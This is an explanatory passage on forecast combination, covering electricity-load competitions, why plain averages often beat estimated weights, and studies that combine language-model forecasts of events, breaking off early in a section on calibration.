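Many entrants to the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions, which began in 2012, already combined forecasts. Their leading methods included additive models, parametric regressions, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each to correct the errors that remain.

In a later competition, teams forecast electricity demand from 18 January to 16 February 2021 for an undisclosed city with an average load of about 1,100 MW. They received data up to 08:00 and forecast every hour of the following day. According to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021), two of the top three teams used online aggregation.

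The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), describe their method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They adapted several kinds of model to recent data, including additive models and neural networks, and then combined the forecasts. Two corrections also helped. A statistical correction reduced the average error of the supplied temperature forecasts in 2020 from 3.0°C to 1.7°C. Correcting a neural network's load forecasts with its latest errors reduced its MAE by 57% in the test period, far more than combining did in any of the studies above.

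Ziel's entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021), came third. It used four types of model with eight training periods, from 28 days to about three years. Models trained on short periods adapt to new habits, while those trained on long periods have more information about rare events and the seasons. The models' weights could differ by forecast hour, and the method smoothed them. Adding neural networks and gradient boosting did not make the combination more accurate, perhaps because most of the important effects were linear.

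The organisers found no significant difference between the top three teams, so the final ranking is weak evidence about which method is best. But contestants could not tune their entries to the test outcomes, because they were forecasting future loads. The winners' paper reports results for a version they improved after the competition, so those results are less protected against such tuning.

In most other studies, researchers choose a method and test it on existing data. In *A novel stacked generalization ensemble-based hybrid LGBM-XGB-MLP model*, Massaoudi, Refaat and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to combine two gradient-boosting models and reported that the combined model beat 11 other methods. They tested it on data from Malaysia and New England, and two places are too few to show how often such a model would outperform other methods elsewhere.

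### A pretrained model in Belgium

Lag-Llama is a time-series foundation model that can forecast a series it was never trained on. In *Enhancing Transformer-Based Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Modi and Pan (2025) combined it with AutoGluon, a toolkit that automatically selects, tunes and combines statistical and machine-learning models. They gave both systems one, three or five weeks of past hourly data from Belgium and used each to forecast the next 24 hours. They then used linear regression to fit separate weights for combining the two forecasts at each hour ahead. The table shows the mean squared errors one hour ahead and Lag-Llama's weights.

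| Past data | Lag-Llama | AutoGluon | Plain average | Stacked regression | Lag-Llama's weight, 1 hour ahead | Its highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,288 | 1,074 | 990 | 959 | 0.33 | 0.48 (17 hours) |
| 3 weeks | 816 | 719 | 634 | 628 | 0.40 | 0.59 (16 hours) |
| 5 weeks | 488 | 203 | 265 | 196 | 0.01 | 0.32 (15 hours) |

With one or three weeks of data, AutoGluon and Lag-Llama were about equally accurate, and a plain average of their forecasts achieved most of the gain available from combining them. With five weeks, AutoGluon was much more accurate, so the plain average had a mean squared error 31% higher than AutoGluon's. Stacking avoided this by giving Lag-Llama almost no weight in forecasts one hour ahead, but improved on AutoGluon by only 3%.

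In Modi and Pan's results, the weights shift towards Lag-Llama as the amount of past data grows from one week to three. With five weeks, Lag-Llama's weight is lower at every horizon than with three. Their conclusion that more past data shifts the weights towards Lag-Llama therefore holds only between one and three weeks.

They also report that "bagging" reduced Lag-Llama's mean squared error by 23% to 54%. This method averages repeated samples drawn from Lag-Llama's 100 simulated forecasts, but averaging the 100 forecasts directly gives almost exactly the same number. The bagged errors of 1,297, 795 and 486 are nearly identical to Lag-Llama's errors in the table, which are based on that simple average. The reported gain therefore comes from averaging the simulations, not from resampling them.

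More fundamentally, the reported errors look too small. If the data are in megawatts, as the paper states, a mean squared error of 196 corresponds to an RMSE of 14 MW, or about 0.14% of Belgian demand, which is roughly 10,000 MW. A model without weather data could not plausibly be that accurate, even one hour ahead. The paper may have misdescribed the units, or perhaps the series itself.

The experiment covers one country and has no naive benchmark, such as repeating the last hour's value or the value from the same hour the day before. This comparison would have shown how much of the accuracy simple repetition could achieve, which is especially important to check for a foundation model.

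## Why is a plain average so often enough?

Combination weights estimated from past errors often do worse than equal weights. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory a plain average can never beat the best weights, since equal weights are one of the possible choices. There are clear exceptions, such as Italy's load, where a plain average had more than twice the error of the official forecast.

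The name comes from Stock and Watson's *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004). They forecast economic growth in seven countries with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, making a separate forecast from each of up to 73 predictors per country. The individual forecasts were on average less accurate than a benchmark that used only past growth, but combinations of them often beat it. The most successful combinations, including the plain mean, depended least on how accurate each forecast had recently been.

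Other economic data have given similar results. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) tried performance-based weights, least squares, trimmed means and other schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Only a few of these schemes beat equal weights for GDP growth and unemployment.

### The cost of estimating a weight

The usual explanation is that estimated weights are noisy. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations and a second look at some of Stock and Watson's earlier results. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, later worked out the theory. Suppose the estimated weight $\hat{w}$ on the second of two unbiased forecasts is independent of the new forecasts. The variance of the combined error is then

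$$V(\mathrm{E}\,\hat{w}) + \mathrm{var}(\hat{w})\,D, \qquad D = \mathrm{var}(f_1 - f_2) = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2.$$

The first term is the variance we would get if the weight were fixed at its average estimate. The second is the variance added by noise in the estimated weight, which is larger when the forecasts tend to be far apart. Equal weights avoid this added variance because they don't have to be estimated.

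Equal weights also increase the variance, because the best weight $w^*$ is rarely exactly one half. The variance with any fixed weight $w$ is $V^* + D(w - w^*)^2$, so equal weights add $D(\tfrac{1}{2} - w^*)^2$ above $V^*$. An estimated weight $\hat{w}$ that is right on average adds $D\,\mathrm{var}(\hat{w})$. The estimated weight is therefore better only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

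Suppose two load forecasts have RMSEs of 50 and 55 MW and an error correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the weaker forecast is 0.27, which gives a mean squared error of 2,420. Equal weights give 2,481, so perfect knowledge of the weights would reduce the mean squared error by only 2.5%. A forecaster who estimates the weight by regression from $T$ independent days adds about $V^*/T$ to the best possible value:

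| Past days | Standard error of the weight | Expected mean squared error | Compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 2,662 | +7.3% |
| 20 | 0.33 | 2,541 | +2.4% |
| 40 | 0.23 | 2,481 | 0.0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 2,444 | -1.5% |
| 365 | 0.08 | 2,427 | -2.2% |

It takes about 40 days for the estimated weight to catch up with the plain average, and a year of data gains only 2.2%.

Combining $n$ forecasts requires estimating $n-1$ free weights, and the noise in those estimates raises the mean squared error by a fraction of roughly $(n-1)/T$, where $T$ is the number of past outcomes used. With the 164 quarters in Stock and Watson's period, fitting unrestricted weights to 73 forecasts would add at least 44% to the error, and the gain from ideal weights would hardly ever make up for that. Load forecasters have far more data, but neighbouring errors are similar, so the 2,688 values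 in four weeks of quarter-hourly loads amount to far fewer independent outcomes.

The formula assumes that the estimated weight is unrelated to the new forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the two are related, the combination can be biased even when its members are not. They also point out that a combination with estimated weights may be less accurate than one of its members.

### Similar forecasters and drifting weights

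Noise in the estimated weights would matter less if the best weights were far from equal. For two forecasts, ideal weights reduce the error variance by at most $(s_2^2 - s_1^2)^2/4D$ compared with equal weights, where $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the forecasts' error variances and $D$ is the variance of the difference between their errors. This reduction is zero when the forecasts are equally accurate, whatever their correlation. Competing forecasts tend to be about equally accurate, so there is often little to gain.

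High correlation makes the estimated weights vary widely, but it also brings the forecasts closer together, so a wrong weight does less harm. These effects cancel in the formula, so the loss from noise is still about $V^*/T$. The greater danger is that the forecasters' relative accuracy changes after the weights are fitted.

Suppose the two load forecasts swap accuracy, so that the one that was better now has an RMSE of 55 MW and the other has 50 MW. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, keeping the weights that were best before the swap gives a mean squared error 7% higher than equal weights do. If the correlation is 0.95, the best weights before the swap were 1.38 and -0.38, and keeping them gives a mean squared error 26% higher than equal weights do.

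Stock and Watson's individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and they found the success of the mean hard to explain if the relationships in the data stay the same. Noise can explain it even then, so their result does not prove that drift in those relationships was the cause. Drift is also less of a problem when outcomes arrive every day. In the French load data, updating the weights beat the plain average by 14%, partly because the best weights were changing.

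### What happens as forecasters are added

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024) simulated groups of 4, 10 and 20 forecasters. One of their methods calculated weights from all the variances and covariances of the forecasters' errors, and required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The table shows this method's mean squared error when the weights came from 100 past outcomes. In the first setting, the forecasters seem to have been about equally accurate, since weighting them by past accuracy alone gained nothing. Their accuracy differed more in the second setting.

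| Forecasters | Similar: relative to plain average | Similar: relative to best forecaster | Different: relative to plain average | Different: relative to best forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The paper reports the ratios to the plain average of the same forecasters, and dividing them by the best forecaster's ratio gives the other columns. When the forecasters are similar, both the covariance weights and the plain average improve relative to the best single forecaster as the group grows. The plain average improves faster, so the covariance weights look worse when measured against it.

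In five of the six settings, the error of the covariance weights relative to the plain average rose as forecasters were added. (The paper's text says this relative error falls, but its tables contradict that.) In the sixth setting, where the forecasters differed, the covariance weights gained more from each addition because there was more to learn about which forecasters were good.

Restricting the weights probably prevented much worse results. If equal weights are ideal, the $(n-1)/T$ rule implies that free weights would add about 3%, 9% and 19% to the mean squared error for groups of 4, 10 and 20 forecasters. The restricted weights added 3%, 7% and 9%. They did far worse when missed reports left gaps in the record. With 20 similar forecasters, the weighted forecast's mean squared error was then more than double the plain average's.

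Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also combined three models' forecasts of 23 daily series of Australian power generation. The covariance weights had an MAE 3% higher than the plain average and a mean squared error 9% higher, while inverse-error weights performed almost the same as equal ones. None of these differences was clearly significant. The covariance weights were also at a disadvantage because they were estimated from the models' errors on their own training data, and the same weights, based on one-day-ahead errors, were used for the whole week. The covariance weights' mean squared error was 3% higher than the plain average's one day ahead and 11% higher seven days ahead.

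### A large test that favours learned weights

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence against the puzzle. It compares 33 ways of combining 11 base models on 50 datasets, several of them about electricity. The datasets contain about 90,000 series in total. For each one, the combiners learned from the base models' forecasts for five past periods that the models had not seen in training. The table shows average errors relative to the median of the base forecasts. The probabilistic scores use the quantile loss.

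| Method | Single-number forecasts | Probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model with the best past score | 1.026 | 1.001 |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| Greedy selection | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Linear weights | 0.975 | 0.947 |
| Nonlinear model | 1.033 | 1.011 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.954 | 0.945 |

Greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the combination, and may choose the same one many times. A model chosen in 30 of 100 rounds has a weight of 0.3. Multi-layer stacking trains 14 combiners, then uses greedy selection to combine their forecasts. It had the lowest average error, but for probabilistic forecasts it was only 0.2% better than linear weights and took about 12 minutes to train instead of 11 seconds.

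Bosch and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the puzzle. They show that learned weights can beat simple averages across many kinds of data, but under favourable conditions. For single-number forecasts, the linear method in the table learned only one weight per model and used it for every series in a dataset. One of the electricity datasets has 321 series and a 48-hour horizon, so five past periods supplied 77,040 values for fitting 11 weights. Even if many of those values were closely related, this is a very different problem from fitting 73 weights to 164 quarters.

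The comparison also slightly favors the linear method. The table shows the best-ranked method of each type, chosen by its results on the same 50 datasets, and there were 18 linear methods to choose from but only two simple averages. The 2.5% gain for single-number forecasts is therefore probably a little too high.

The benefit of weighting depends partly on which models are combined. When Bosch and colleagues removed the five most accurate base models, the linear weights' advantage for probabilistic forecasts fell from 5.3% to 2.2%, and weights based on past accuracy lost almost all of theirs. Without the strongest models, there was less to gain from distinguishing good models from bad ones. Multi-layer stacking kept its 5% advantage, however, so differences in accuracy between models are not the only reason to learn a combination.

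Some older results also favour weighting. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found that two of them beat the unweighted average. Smith and Wallis objected to the puzzle on different grounds. Claeskens and colleagues quote them as saying that the plain average's advantage in one of Stock and Watson's examples had "no practical significance". This seems true of many published comparisons. In the example with two load forecasts, ideal and equal weights differ by only 1.2% in RMSE, so the choice between them hardly matters.

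### Between equal and fully estimated weights

Smith and Wallis recommend reducing the noise by using inverse-error weights, which ignore the correlations. With 20 days of data in the load example, this would cut the weight's standard error from 0.33 to about 0.07. The expected mean squared error would be about 2,464, lower than with either equal weights or the full formula.

Ignoring the correlation between forecast errors is safest when the forecasts are about equally accurate. For two forecasts with known error variances, a bound from Claeskens and colleagues implies that weighting each forecast by the inverse of its error variance gives a combined forecast with at most $1/(1-r^2)$ times the error variance that the ideal weights would give, where $r$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is up to 2.8 times the variance. The ratio gets close to this limit only if one forecast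 is far more accurate than the other, and there is no loss if they are equally accurate.

Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equal ones. For two forecasts, the new weight is

$$w_{\text{shrunk}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + k(\hat{w} - \tfrac{1}{2}), \qquad k = \frac{(w^* - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}{(w^* - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + \mathrm{var}(\hat{w})},$$

where this value of $k$ minimises the expected squared error. With 20 days of data, $k$ is 0.34, so an estimated weight of 0.2 would become 0.4. The expected mean squared error falls to 2,461, compared with 2,541 without shrinkage. In practice nobody knows $w^*$, so forecasters tune $k$ on later data, like a ridge penalty. It is not a guaranteed improvement: Timmermann and colleagues included a form of shrinkage among the schemes they tried on the European survey.

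Trimming means removing weak forecasts and averaging the rest. Suppose four forecasts each have an RMSE of 50 MW and every pair has an error correlation of 0.8. Their average has an RMSE of 46 MW. Adding a fifth forecast with an RMSE of 100 MW and the same correlation with the others raises this to 55 MW, so it is better left out. But if the fifth forecast's errors were uncorrelated with the others', adding it would reduce the RMSE to 42 MW. Forecasters should therefore compare the average with and without a forecast before removing it, rather than trimming on individual accuracy alone. For example, the forecast that treated every day of the French lockdown as a Saturday would have been removed for its low accuracy, but it improved the combination.

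The median needs no estimated weights and limits the effect of a forecast that goes badly wrong. If five forecasts are 1,000, 1,010, 1,020, 1,030 and 1,400 MW, their mean is 1,092 MW and their median is 1,020 MW. The median ranked above the mean in Bosch and colleagues' test and was more accurate in Dudek's study of 35 countries. However, it also limits the effect of an unusual forecast that happens to be right.

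### How to choose

A sensible first step is to compare the plain average with its best member on past outcomes. If the best member was clearly more accurate, the members are too unequal for a plain average. The next step is to compare the hoped-for gain from learned weights with $(n-1)/T$. With ten forecasters and a hoped-for gain of 5% in mean squared error, it takes about 180 independent outcomes for the gain to offset the error from estimating the weights. Only outcomes from a period when the best weights were fairly stable should count.

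| Members | Few outcomes | Many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | Plain average, or the median if large errors are common | Plain average, unless learned weights win on later data |
| Very unequal accuracy | Trimming or inverse-error weights | Stacked regression with non-negative weights that sum to one |

*The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, a simulation study of newer weighting algorithms, found that their performance worsened rapidly as the number of candidate forecasts grew. Someone with many similar models and a short record could average the models within each type and then estimate weights for only the two or three resulting averages.

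## Does combining language models make their event forecasts more accurate?

An average of several language-model forecasts is usually a little more accurate than one of those forecasts picked at random, but it is harder for the average to beat the best single model. Some studies report larger gains from learned weights, but those gains may come partly from correcting a bias that all the models share, which a forecaster could do with one model.

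### Where the questions come from

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers are not yet known. The questions come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and real-world datasets. Language models and people give probabilities, which are scored as the answers become known. By June 2026, ForecastBench had run 30 rounds, with forecasts from 313 model configurations (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*). Some questions combine two events, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, or only in the first.

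In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on this benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the questions can be answered from sports databases and climate records alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so neither is neutral.

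The other main benchmark, *FutureEval*, is a series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus for bots, which are programs that research a question and submit a forecast. Metaculus ranks the bots against one another and compares them with a team of ten professional human forecasters. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

In a much smaller early test in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors took the median of twelve language models' probabilities on 31 questions from a live tournament. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reports that the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could have detected only a large difference. It also left open whether a better method than the median could beat the best of the twelve models.

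### Running one system several times

A language model can give different probabilities each time it is asked the same question, particularly if it searches the news first and finds different articles. The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average these repeated runs. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system built on this idea at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research a question independently and each gives a probability. A supervisor, also a language-model agent, then looks at where they disagree, and a final statistical step adjusts the result.

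They compared ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model merges the ten | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that searches again | 0.1125 |

The mean of the forecasts was 3.6% better than a single forecast. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging made almost no difference. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about prediction-market questions, the score improved sharply from one run to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen.

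The gain levels off because averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from run to run, as with any forecasters whose errors are correlated. The scores for one run and for the mean of ten imply that unlimited runs would score about 0.1135, and that the probabilities from different runs on the same question typically vary by about 7 percentage points. Averaging five runs achieves 80% of the possible gain, and averaging ten achieves 90%. Nearly all of the score comes from errors that the system makes in every run.

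A language model that merged ten agents' forecasts scored 2.5% worse than the mean of those forecasts, even though it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their probabilities. Alur and colleagues examined the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outlying opinions. If nine agents forecast 10% and one forecasts 60%, the mean is 15%, but a model that gives too much weight to the tenth agent's reasoning may go much higher. Picking a single forecast scored even worse, because it loses the benefit of averaging.

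The supervisor that searched again listed the points on which the agents disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened before, and looked them up. It then gave a new probability and a confidence level. The system used the new probability only if the confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean. The resulting forecasts scored 1.3% better than the mean.

New evidence plausibly explains the improvement, because the merging model could only rearrange what the agents had already found. But the supervisor could also fall back on the mean when its confidence was low, which the merging model could not do, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed. The supervisor's score also differed from the mean's by only 0.0015. The score for a single forecast changed by more than that between two experiments, from 0.1182 to 0.1199, although a single forecast is noisier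 than an average of ten. Platt scaling, the final adjustment, helped more than the supervisor did.

### Which models belong in a team?

A different model may not share the errors that one system repeats in every run. In June 2026, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic investigated how best to allocate five forecasts per question among models. They used four off-the-shelf models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. The models used the same research process to answer 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025.

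There are 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Because of the limit of three, this experiment does not directly test running the best model five times.

The score for each question was

$$100\,(1 + \log_2 q),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Aitchison and colleagues removed each model in turn and found the best team that could do without it. Losing Grok 4 cost about 1.7 points per question and losing the specially trained model about 0.6. Losing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro cost less than 0.1.

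Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 tended to give similar probabilities and could stand in for one another. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, whereas also giving weight to the specially trained model added about 2.7 points. Similarly, during the French lockdown, a poor load forecast with unusual errors improved the combination.

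The result for Grok 4 is less certain than the explanation. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions that they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. One question could be enough to change the models' ranking by contribution, although they regard that ranking as robust and only the exact sizes of the contributions as uncertain. If four forecasts give the actual outcome a 5% chance and Grok 4 gives it 80%, Grok 4 raises the team's average from 5% to 20%. That adds 200 points to the team's score on that question, or an average of 1.8 points per question over the whole test.

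### Can two weaker models match a stronger one?

Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on a much larger scale in September 2026, using forecasts that ForecastBench had already collected. Their 70 forecasters range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1 (2023) to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). Few of them had answered the same questions, so the researchers formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 forecasters who had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes-or-no items, called subquestions.

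In every group, they set aside the most accurate forecaster and combined the others in pairs. They fitted the weights on half of the subquestions and scored each pair on the other half. The weights could not be negative but did not have to sum to one.

They combined the probabilities in two ways. A linear pool adds up the weighted probabilities directly. A log-odds pool first converts each probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converts the weighted sum back into a probability at the end. For two forecasts these are

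$$p_{\text{lin}} = \min\{1,\; w_1p_1 + w_2p_2\}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = w_1\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + w_2\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Forecasts of 60% and 90% combine to give 75% in the linear pool and 79% in the log-odds pool when each has a weight of one half. The table shows how 1,121 pairs performed.

| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs at least as good as both members | Groups with at least one pair that matched or beat the strongest model |
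|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 95.7% | 11 of 16 |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 91.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Plain mean | 6.2% | 65.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |

The "11 of 16" figure depends on hindsight. It counts a group as a success if any one of its pairs matched the strongest model, and groups had 70 pairs on average. Someone who wanted to use a pair would have to choose it before seeing the test results. The measure is lenient: the plain mean succeeded in half the groups, although only one pair in sixteen matched the strongest model. However, hindsight may also have made the strongest model harder to beat, because Peng and colleagues chose it by its test score, which may have been partly luck. The 28.1% figure is a better guide to what a typical pair can do.

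The training and test halves are not fully separate either. The researchers divided the subquestions at random, so parts of the same rain question could be in both halves. If one model badly misjudged an event, it probably did so in every subquestion about that event, and weights fitted to one half would then favour the model that also did better in the other. This could happen even though two weights are too few to fit hundreds of answers individually. The random division also mixes the dates, whereas a real forecaster can learn only from questions that have already closed.

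In separate tests on politics and finance, the researchers kept all parts of a question in the same half of the data. With learned linear weights, 22% of the politics pairs and 82% of the finance pairs still matched the strongest model, so related subquestions cannot fully explain the result.

### How much of the gain comes from lowering every forecast?

A linear pool can lower every probability at once because its weights need not sum to one. With weights of 0.35 each, forecasts of 10% and 40% combine to 17.5%, compared with a mean of 25%. This helps if the models overestimate the probability of most events. The log-odds pool cannot make this correction, because weights that sum to less than one move its result towards 50%. With the same weights, it combines the two forecasts to 29%. The log-odds pool had as many weights to learn as the linear pool but did hardly better than the plain mean.

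The fitted weights suggest that lowering the forecasts mattered a lot. In nine of the 16 groups, the best linear pair had weights that summed to between 0.66 and 0.80, and it matched or beat the strongest model in eight of those nine. In the other seven groups, the weights summed to between 0.99 and 1.06, and the best pair did so in only three. Those seven groups contain only models from 2025 or later, but the models also answered different questions from those in the other nine, so their age may not be the reason.

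The best "pair" in the finance group effectively used only one model, because it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and the other model a weight of zero, to four decimal places. Its Brier score was 0.201, which is 19% better than the 0.247 of the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus. Cutting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probabilities almost in half was enough to achieve this. If 28% of those events happened, a forecaster who said 28% every time would have scored about the same.

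Peng and colleagues checked for this kind of effect by recalibrating each weaker model on its own, with Platt scaling fitted to the training half. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in seven groups, but it matched or beat the best pair in only two. They conclude that recalibration cannot generally explain the gains. This is fair, but the strongest model kept its original probabilities, so the test does not show whether a pair could beat it after the same correction. The best pair was also chosen from more candidates, since each group had about 12 weaker models but 70 pairs. Requiring the weights to sum to one would have been a more direct test.

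Combining more than two models added little. At least one combination of three models matched the strongest model in 12 groups, compared with 11 for pairs and 11 for combinations of four or five. A cheaper pair matched the strongest model in only two of the 16 groups. In one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together cost $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $15 for Claude 3 Opus, and their Brier score was 15% lower.

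### When the models may already know the answer

Testing models on old questions risks training-data contamination. If an event happened before a model's training data ends, the model may reproduce the outcome from that data instead of predicting it. This can make a newer model look like a better forecaster only because its data are more recent. It can also distort learned combination weights, since a model that reproduces many of the outcomes used to fit them will count too heavily in forecasts for new questions.

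Douven measured the problem in July 2026 by testing 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet with play money. Ten were cloud services: three versions each of Claude, GPT and Gemini, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and one DeepSeek model. The other five, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were small enough to run locally. None of the models could search the internet.

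Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the questions that closed before its training data ended, but on 44% of the later ones. On the original 208 questions, the average of the small models had a Brier score 36% higher than the average of the cloud models. On the 94 questions that closed after every model's training data ended, it was 9% higher. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth on those 94 questions, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

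Douven used the 94 later questions to compare ways of combining all 15 models, and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions. Logistic regression works like the linear regressions used for load, except that it passes the weighted sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
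| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The mean was much worse than forecasting 50% every time. The neural network was also worse, but by less. Logistic regression improved on the mean by 23%, but on a constant 50% by less than 4%. Forecasting 50% every time, without using the models, would have achieved 0.063 of logistic regression's 0.072 advantage over the mean, or seven-eighths.

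More caution would have helped so much because the mean forecast contained almost no information about which events would happen. Its AUC was 0.498, no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. If forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and about half the events happen, their Brier score is roughly 0.25 plus their average squared distance from 50%, which was 0.063 for the mean. Halving every forecast's distance from 50% would divide that 0.063 by four and give a score of about 0.266, almost the same as the neural network's.

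The results on individual questions also suggest that logistic regression did better by making more cautious forecasts. It was closer to the truth than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have gained by avoiding a few very large errors. Simply moving the mean towards 50% would have brought it closer to the truth on the same number of questions, because the mean was on the wrong side of 50% on 46 of them.

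Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.633 and the neural network 0.657. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, which doesn't change when they all move towards 50%, so caution does not fully explain why both methods did better than the mean. Both also used some information that is lost in averaging. With 94 questions, though, 0.633 is only a little more than two standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

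Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. The regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (a correlation of 0.48), while weight size had almost no correlation with accuracy (-0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 is not significant at the usual 5% level. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Negative weights can be correct when errors are highly correlated, but with only 160 training questions they can also be noise.

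A formula that uses just two models shows the role of caution more clearly. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and passes the difference through the same curve as logistic regression. The result is always between 27% and 73%, and is exactly 50% when the two models agree. On the 94 questions it scored 0.243, nearly as good as the regression with all 15 models. Douven derived the formula from a neural network whose training data included 48 of those questions, so the test was not entirely independent. A simpler comparison would be to move the plain mean toward 50% by an amount learned from older questions.

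Combining forecasts could not supply the recent news that these models all lacked. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within about a week. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search. Without search it was 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%.

### What happened when every bot joined the team?

In the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament, every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the top ten. The top-ten team scored -0.26 against the professionals, where 0 would mean that the two teams were equally accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that this difference was far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots scored -12.08.

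The full team trailed the professionals by slightly more than the top-ten team had in the third quarter of 2024, when the top ten scored -11.3. Adding the other 264 bots therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as the best bots had improved in two years. In a plain average of 274 forecasts, the ten best would have less than 4% of the weight. The others could make up for this only if they were nearly as accurate or had very different errors. Many probably had similar errors, since bot-makers tend to use the same few models. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools, and their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences.

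Better bots mattered more than larger teams. The team of the ten best bots scored -20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and -1.25 in spring 2026. Many of these bots were already combinations, because most winning bots average several forecasts before submitting one. But anyone building such a team has to choose its members before the tournament, without knowing which ten of the 274 bots will score highest.

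## Does combining make probabilities better calibrated?

Averaging probabilities tends to make them too cautious, even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The average can still have a better Brier score than the individual forecasts, and a forecaster with enough past outcomes can correct the excess caution. The right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share.

### Why averaging adds caution

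A linear pool whose weights sum to one is a weighted average, $p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i p_i$. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that such an average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated unless the forecasts are always identical or one of them has all the weight. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) credit Hora (2004) with a similar result.

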